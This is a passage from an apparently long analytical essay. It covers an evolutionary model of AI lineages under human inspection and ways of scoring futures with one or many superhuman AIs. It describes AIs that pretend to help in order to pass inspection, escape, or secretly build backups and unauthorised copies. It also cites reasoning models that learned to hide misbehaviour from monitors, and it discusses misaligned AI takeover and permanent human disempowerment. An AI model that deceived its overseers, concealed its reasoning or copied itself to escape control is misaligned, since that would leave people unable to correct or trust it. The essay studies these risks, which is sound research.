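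| Penalty for AIs judged selfish | Openly selfish | Really helpful | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours AIs that really help only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A milder penalty doesn't outweigh the advantage of being selfish, and a harsher one hurts helpful AIs too much, because inspectors punish a tenth of them by mistake while AIs that only pretend to help always pass.

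More accurate inspections would help more than harsher penalties. If inspectors misjudged 5 percent of AIs instead of 10, genuinely helpful AIs would have higher growth than the pretenders (0.855 against 0.850), even if the penalty stopped every AI judged selfish from reproducing. Developers who want to punish AIs severely should therefore first make sure they seldom punish the wrong ones.

Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. This supports the part of the model about pretence, although the change came from training rather than competition among lineages.

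Penalties also work only while people keep applying them. If people stop punishing selfishness and restore AIs at random, helpful lineages start to shrink relative to selfish ones. Suppose helping reduces growth by 5 percent and there are 50 AI generations for each human generation. If failures are rare, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in a single human generation.

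The decline is slower if people keep favouring helpful AIs after a failure. In three simulations of this kind, an average of at least 87 percent of copies still helped during the first human generation after control ended. The share typically took 12 to 45 human generations to fall close to its long-run level of 20 to 48 percent. People might therefore see AIs behave well for a lifetime and wrongly conclude that selection favoured good behaviour.

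To punish AIs, people also have to be able to manage without them. Lo and Zhao apply the insurance calculation to human independence, such as keeping doctors who can diagnose patients without an AI. If AI systems fail in 6 percent of human generations and independence reduces people's growth by 30 percent, selection favours independence in 20 percent of cases. As AIs become more reliable, fewer people will keep the skills needed to control them.

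### What the model leaves out

Real AIs may plan, unlike those in the model. An AI that understood why people restored it might help them while secretly building backups, then stop helping once it no longer needed them. In the model, the change from helpful to selfish usually takes many generations because selfish lineages have to outgrow helpful ones, but an AI that planned could make it in a day. Planning could also make AIs more helpful, since an AI that foresaw a failure could see that helping people was in its interest without waiting for selfish lineages to die out.

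Copies may also coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. If every copy in a lineage has to behave alike, the lineage can no longer insure itself by mixing behaviours. Lo and Zhao find that selection then usually favours either always helping or never helping. In the restoration example, such a lineage would stop helping once about 32 percent of selfish copies could restore themselves, instead of 50 percent.

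The model also leaves out politics. Governments could require careful checks, tax the companies that benefit from them, or forbid AIs to own backup computers. They could also protect a dangerous AI because it was useful in war. Developers can retrain an AI that behaves badly instead of waiting for its lineage to shrink. As long as they do this often and well, Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs describes the situation better than Lo and Zhao's model.

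Owners may not try to reward AIs for helping humanity. After a power cut, a company will probably restart whichever AIs earn it the most money. An AI that persuades lonely people to spend their savings might be restarted before one that gives free medical advice. The model's insurance works only if the people who control the computers reward what is good for people generally, and they may profit more from rewarding something else.

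### What would count as evidence?

Researchers could start with records of real failures, checking which AIs operators restored first and whether a good record of helping people made any difference. If operators chose based only on revenue, the mechanism would have little effect in today's economy, though it might work if laws changed how operators chose. It would also be a bad sign if more AIs began to pay for their own computing power or keep unauthorised copies.

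Researchers could compare each new model with older ones to find out whether selection matters more than deliberate design. If new models mostly behaved as their developers intended, regardless of which traits had sold well before, that would favour the domestication view. If they kept acquiring traits that spread well but that developers were trying to remove, Hendrycks's view would look stronger.

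Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by letting populations of small AI agents compete for computing time, disabling all the copies at random intervals, and having people restore them with a fixed accuracy. If the failure rates and other parameters matched those in the restoration example, helpfulness should vanish when restoration is 60 percent accurate, settle near 40 percent when it is 75 percent accurate, and settle near 70 percent when it is 90 percent accurate. Researchers could also let some agents keep private backups, which should make those agents less helpful. They would need to repeat the experiment with agents that could plan and talk to one another, since a result that held only for simple agents would be weak evidence about superhuman ones.

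## How to score such futures

Selection could leave people alive and comfortable on Earth while AIs with different goals take most of the stars. That future is hard to call simply good or bad, as are most futures with many superhuman AIs, so we need a finer scale to compare them.

### Seven classes of future

Rob Bensinger edited and expanded Soares's 2022 essay on why people shouldn't give up superhuman AI forever. In it, they sort futures into seven classes by what happens to the part of the universe that people could reach.

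| Class | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | It achieves at least 95 percent of its potential value |
| Weak utopia | It loses more than 5 percent, but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations, where people fulfil their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
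| Conscious meh | It is worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | It is equally middling, with little or no conscious experience, such as a universe of tiny paperclips |
| Weak dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as a strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

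Bensinger asked Soares how likely each class was in four scenarios: people align a superintelligence, people never build one, an alien species with its own aligned superintelligence takes over, or a misaligned AI takes over.

Soares expects a misaligned AI to produce a wasteland, usually an "unconscious meh". He guesses that alien rule would on average be better than an empty universe, but orders of magnitude worse than a future run by ordinary people without superintelligence. He put the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at 25 to 33 percent, and the chance of huge mistakes in his thinking about this at about one in four. Since he expects aliens or their AI to overpower people who never build a superintelligence, how good he thinks that scenario would be depends heavily on these guesses.

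Soares warned that these rough probabilities did not come from a quantitative model. He gave them because words like "likely" would have been even less informative. The probabilities help explain what he believes, but they are weak evidence about what will happen.

The classes also work poorly for a universe that several AIs divide among themselves. Suppose AIs with good values make the best possible use of a tenth of it and the rest becomes paperclips. That future achieves 10 percent of its potential. It could still be a weak utopia, because Soares thinks ordinary human civilisations would achieve far less than an aligned superintelligence. A future that achieves 90 percent is in the same class, although it is nine times as good.

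### Survival times flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) scores futures with numbers instead of classes. He multiplies the chance that we survive by the value of the future if we do. Surviving here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1.

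You score any other future by comparing it with a gamble. If a future seems exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, it is worth 0.3.

MacAskill thinks the chance of survival is above 80 percent, but that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve less than 10 percent of what it could. If we use 80 and 10 percent, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 0.1. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain 36 times as large. He isn't confident that people should put improving these futures ahead of survival, though, because it's unclear how much anyone can improve them.

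His low figure for flourishing comes partly from an argument he makes with Moorhouse that a single flaw can spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Suppose value is the product of six factors, such as freedom, happiness and how people treat digital minds. If the factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, three-quarters of futures score below about 0.034.

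Those futures are random, however, whereas people can aim for a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. They doubt that people will aim at the best future in the same way. Even with superintelligent advisers, people might reach different conclusions because they started from different values, or reject advice they disliked.

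Survival and flourishing may also depend on each other. A world that only just avoids destroying itself is probably badly coordinated, so it may waste more of its future than a world that was never in danger. If so, the value of saving it is lower than the average value of surviving worlds.

Extinction may not deserve a score of 0 either. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the case where aliens would settle most of the stars anyway and use them about as well as people would. Human extinction would then lose little of the universe's value, but a misaligned AI that expanded into space could lose much more by taking stars from aliens who would have used them better. One proposed precaution is to make early AIs prefer not to colonise space. If Carlsmith is right that no aliens are within reach, extinction still scores close to 0.

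### A tenth of everything, or one chance in ten

Suppose you can choose between a 10 percent chance that good values control the whole universe and a certainty that they control a tenth of it. A future with a single AI that has a 10 percent chance of good goals is like the first option, while a future with many AIs, of which a tenth turn out well, is closer to the second.

Let v(s) be the value of a future in which good values control a share s of all resources, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. A gamble with a 10% chance of full control is worth 0.1 × v(1) = 0.1, whatever the shape of the curve between those points. A certain 10% share is worth v(0.1), which does depend on the shape. If value is proportional to the share, v(0.1) is 0.1 and the options tie. If value rises with the square root of the share, v(0.1) is about 0.32, so the certain share is worth about three times as much as the gamble.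 If any share below half is worth nothing, v(0.1) is 0 and the gamble is better.

The guaranteed share is only an ideal case, because AIs can fail together. In every row below, good values control 10 percent of resources on average, but the risk differs. In the last column, shares of half or more count in proportion to their size.

| Future | Proportional | Square root | Nothing below half |
|---|---|---|---|
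| One AI with a 10% chance of good values | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A certain 10% share | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Ten equal AIs, each with an independent 10% chance | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| A 50% chance that the methods work, and a 20% share if they do | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Many AIs that all succeed or all fail, with a 10% chance of success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Having more AIs improves the score only if their goals are at least partly independent and each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before. Many AIs that all share the same flaw score no better than one on any of these curves. If value is proportional to the share, the number of AIs makes no difference, even when their goals are independent.

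### Does a second galaxy count as much as the first?

Someone who simply adds up happiness will say that two equally happy galaxies are twice as good as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion wonderfully happy people who live on Earth or nearby and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia. Many people reject that conclusion, and you could avoid it by putting an upper limit on value, so that further galaxies add less and less.

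A limit may not help if it applies to the universe as a whole, including distant aliens. Value would again be roughly proportional to the resources people control, because anything people add is tiny compared with the total, and a small piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. For example, adding 10 to 1,000,000 raises its square root about ten times as much as adding 1 does.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But if you limit the value of good things and the badness of bad things separately, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that devoting just one part in 10²² of all resources to bad things could rule out a mostly great future. That is about one star's worth of resources in the reachable universe, and a universe with thousands of independent AIs seems likely to devote more than that to bad things.

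You can also subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Then a guaranteed tenth of the universe may be nearly as good as all of it, even with some suffering elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most forgiving kind of view but not a very plausible one. If good and bad balanced exactly across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would move the future from worthless to mostly great.

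The curve that gives no value to shares below half fits the view that widespread torture makes a future worthless, if good agents need a majority of the power to outlaw torture. Few people hold exactly this view, but many would find it hard to enjoy their own tenth of the universe while someone tortured prisoners in the rest.

### Trade and waste

Good agents may end up with a much larger share of the value than their starting share of resources, because agents that want different things can trade. Suppose the universe contains 100 units of sunlight and 100 of iron. AIs with good values own 10 units of each, and AIs that want staples own the rest. For the good AIs, a unit of sunlight is worth 1 and a unit of iron 0.1. For the AIs that want staples, a unit of sunlight is worth 0.1 and a unit of iron 1.

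Without trade, the good AIs achieve 11 out of a possible 110, or 10 percent. If they swap all their iron for 10 units of sunlight, they achieve 20, or 18 percent. The staple makers also gain, going from 99 to 108.

How much the good AIs achieve depends heavily on the exchange rate. The staple makers would gain slightly even if they gave up all 90 units of their sunlight for the 10 units of iron, and the good AIs would then achieve 91 percent of what they could have done with the entire universe. At the opposite extreme, the good AIs would get one unit of sunlight for all their iron and be no better off. Competition among many staple-making AIs could move the rate in the good AIs' favour, whereas a single staple maker could hold out for a rate that favours itself.

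Trade can also reduce harm. If the owner of a staple factory cares only about staples, people who care very much whether its workers suffer could pay the owner a little to use machines that feel nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a great future to an expedition looking for an island, in which a small boat may succeed even if the rest of the crew stays on the ship. Similarly, a minority with good values might achieve most of what it wants by compromise.

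But trade works only if owners respect each other's property. It also does little for agents that want the same thing, and nothing for Carlsmith's locusts. Such agents can destroy some of the resources they fight over. If they destroy a fifth of all resources, a 10 percent share shrinks to 8 percent of the original total.

Resources in friendly hands can go to waste too. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. People who own galaxies may run out of selfish uses for them and turn to doing good. But they may also collect galaxies as others collect paintings, or want a larger monument than their neighbour's. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubts that computing power would become the main status symbol unless people reflected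 a lot, and expects such reflection to make them more altruistic.

### Threats and suffering

Agents can trade because they care about different things, but those differences also make threats possible. An AI that doesn't care about suffering might create some, or threaten to, because its rivals would give up resources to prevent it. MacAskill has estimated, in draft work, that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. At ten times, an AI that uses 1 percent of all resources to create suffering would cancel out the happiness that others create with 10 percent.

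Giving in to a threat could make threats worthwhile and attract more of them. The good AIs could refuse, but some rivals might carry out their threats anyway. A single ruler has no rivals to threaten it, which is an advantage over a multipolar world. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the writer Brian Tomasik's similar worry that having more agents compete for the same part of the universe might be dangerous.

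A single ruler could still choose cruelty for its own reasons, and nobody could stop it. The same page quotes MacAskill's 2023 remark that an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something worthless. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who notes that beings whose values have nothing to do with ours would tend to create less of both what we value and what we hate.

### The lives of the AIs

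If AIs can be conscious, a score that counts only humans may leave out nearly everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that there may be vast numbers of digital beings. If owners treated them as property, their lives might be far worse than they could have been, even without suffering. Giving them full rights could also go wrong if human values are what matter, because digital beings might soon have most of the votes and the future might then lose most of its value.

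The score also depends on how we add up lives. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. In Hanson's future of ems, most ems end after a brief task. This future could score very well on the total view if they enjoyed their work. It could still score below zero on a critical-level view, because each life would be too short to contain much wellbeing.

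Competition might push AI workers towards such lives. But the commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doesn't expect most future beings to exist for economic production. If that is right, the minds that AIs and people choose to create for their own sake will affect the score more than working conditions will.

### Four futures compared

We can now compare worlds with one or many AIs, in which the intelligence gap lasts or closes. The inputs are invented.

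- A single AI has a 10 percent chance of good values and otherwise creates nothing of value.
- With many AIs, good ones are certain to hold 10 percent of the power, and rivalry burns a fifth of all resources.
- If the gap closes under a single bad AI, there is a 20 percent chance that people have survived, in which case they win back 30 percent of the universe.
- If the gap closes among many AIs, people understand the bargains better, and the good share doubles to 20 percent before the waste.

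| Future | Proportional | Square root | Nothing below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, lasting gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One AI, closing gap | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Many AIs, lasting gap | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Many AIs, closing gap | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |

The proportional score for the one-AI world with a closing gap is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.15. A closing gap helps in that world only if people survive the bad AI's rise to power and can then act on what they understand.

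If value is proportional to resources, small changes in the assumptions change the ranking. Raising the chance that people survive a single bad AI from 20 to 25 percent puts the one-AI world with a closing gap first, at 0.17. If rivalry used up no resources, the one-AI and many-AI worlds would tie when the gap lasts. An even swap of iron for sunlight would raise the score of the many-AI world with a lasting gap from 0.08 to about 0.15, well above the one-AI world's score.

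Waste matters much less on the square-root curve. When the gap lasts, rivalry would have to waste 90 percent of everything before many AIs scored as low as a single AI. Shared flaws matter more. If all the AIs succeed or fail together, the score for many AIs with a lasting gap falls from 0.28 to 0.09, slightly below the single AI's score.

Suffering can change the ranking on either curve. If threats and conflict turn 1 percent of resources into suffering, and suffering counts four times as much as happiness, we subtract 0.04 from the many-AI scores. If suffering counts ten times as much, we subtract 0.1, and the proportional score for many AIs with a lasting gap becomes −0.02, which is worse than extinction. A cruel single AI would lower the one-AI scores in the same way.

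What the other AIs do with their resources may matter most. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs would make up for a quarter of what people lose. If so, and if value is proportional, the single AI with a lasting gap scores about 0.33 instead of 0.10, and many AIs score 0.26 instead of 0.08. Most of both scores then comes from AIs that don't share human values. Anyone who agrees with Barnett that unaligned AIs are comparable to people in moral value should care more about how much the winners destroy than about who wins.

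### Survival without power

The table leaves out a future in which AIs keep all the power but let people live well on Earth. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, which puts this future in the same category as everyone's death. That may be reasonable when judging futures by what happens across galaxies, but most people facing one of these two futures would see an enormous difference between them.

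The first reason to call it a catastrophe is scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars. If people get one of them and AIs waste the rest, the future achieves almost none of its potential on a proportional view, and only a hundred-billionth of it even on the square-root curve.

People would also have no way to enforce the arrangement. If the AIs had a 1 percent chance of ending it each century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, a short time compared with the life of the sun. People couldn't correct the AIs' mistakes, and might lose the chance to become wiser or explore the stars themselves. Some people think self-government is valuable in itself, so they would object even to a perfectly kind ruler.

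Others could accept such an end. Almost everyone who has ever lived had little say in the course of history, and many of them still had good lives. Most people want their children to have health, love, freedom from fear and something worthwhile to do, none of which requires resources from other galaxies. If AIs guaranteed people a common-sense utopia, someone who thinks value has a low upper limit might score it at 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that figure as an illustration, along with a score of 0.0001 for the same utopia if value has no upper limit.

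The AIs might also use the other stars well. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if those AIs found the right values and acted on them. People would then have lost power, but the universe would have kept most of its value. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on whether you care more about what happens or who decides it. Scoring the lives of people on Earth separately from the use of the stars makes it easier to see which of the two a disagreement is about.

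### When you don't know which view is right

Few people are certain how value grows with resources. One response is to average the scores from different views, weighted by how much you believe each. Suppose you give three views equal weight: one with no limits on value, one with an upper and a lower limit, and one with only an upper limit. If the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on these views respectively, the average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future.

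This method assumes that the distance from extinction to the best future matters equally on every view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it was, even though size matters most on that view.

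The way you combine different views of value can decide which option scores best. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The averaging method above strongly favours the cautious option because, on the view with no limit on badness, dystopia is ten thousand times as bad as the best future is good. If you give each view the same typical spread of scores, the options come out nearly equal. If you compare the views in pairs, by looking for outcomes on which they seem to agree, the ambitious option wins easily.

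The choice between a certain tenth of the universe and a 10 percent chance of all of it depends less on the method. The two options are equally good if value is proportional to resources, and the certain tenth is better if extra resources add less and less value. Someone torn between these views should therefore prefer the certain tenth, however they weigh the two.

That advantage is fragile, because real rivals waste resources. If they waste a fifth of all resources and gain nothing from trade, the certain share falls to 8 percent. It then loses narrowly on the proportional view but still wins on the others, where extra resources add less. The result again depends on how the views are weighed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think views without a limit should usually have more influence when all the options are better than extinction, which would favour the single AI here. Even a modest gain from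 trade would reverse that result, and a small amount of suffering could reverse it again.

MacAskill responds to this uncertainty by aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can reach a near-best future without having chosen one yet. He suggests that in viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. A world of many AIs might preserve more moral views than a single ruler would, but a race to claim other star systems could settle the largest questions before anyone had thought about them.

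A future's higher score also doesn't give anyone the right to gamble on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that you can hope for a risky outcome and still think it very wrong to choose it on behalf of other people. A developer might think a 60 percent chance of the best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, but acting on that view would risk the lives of eight billion people.
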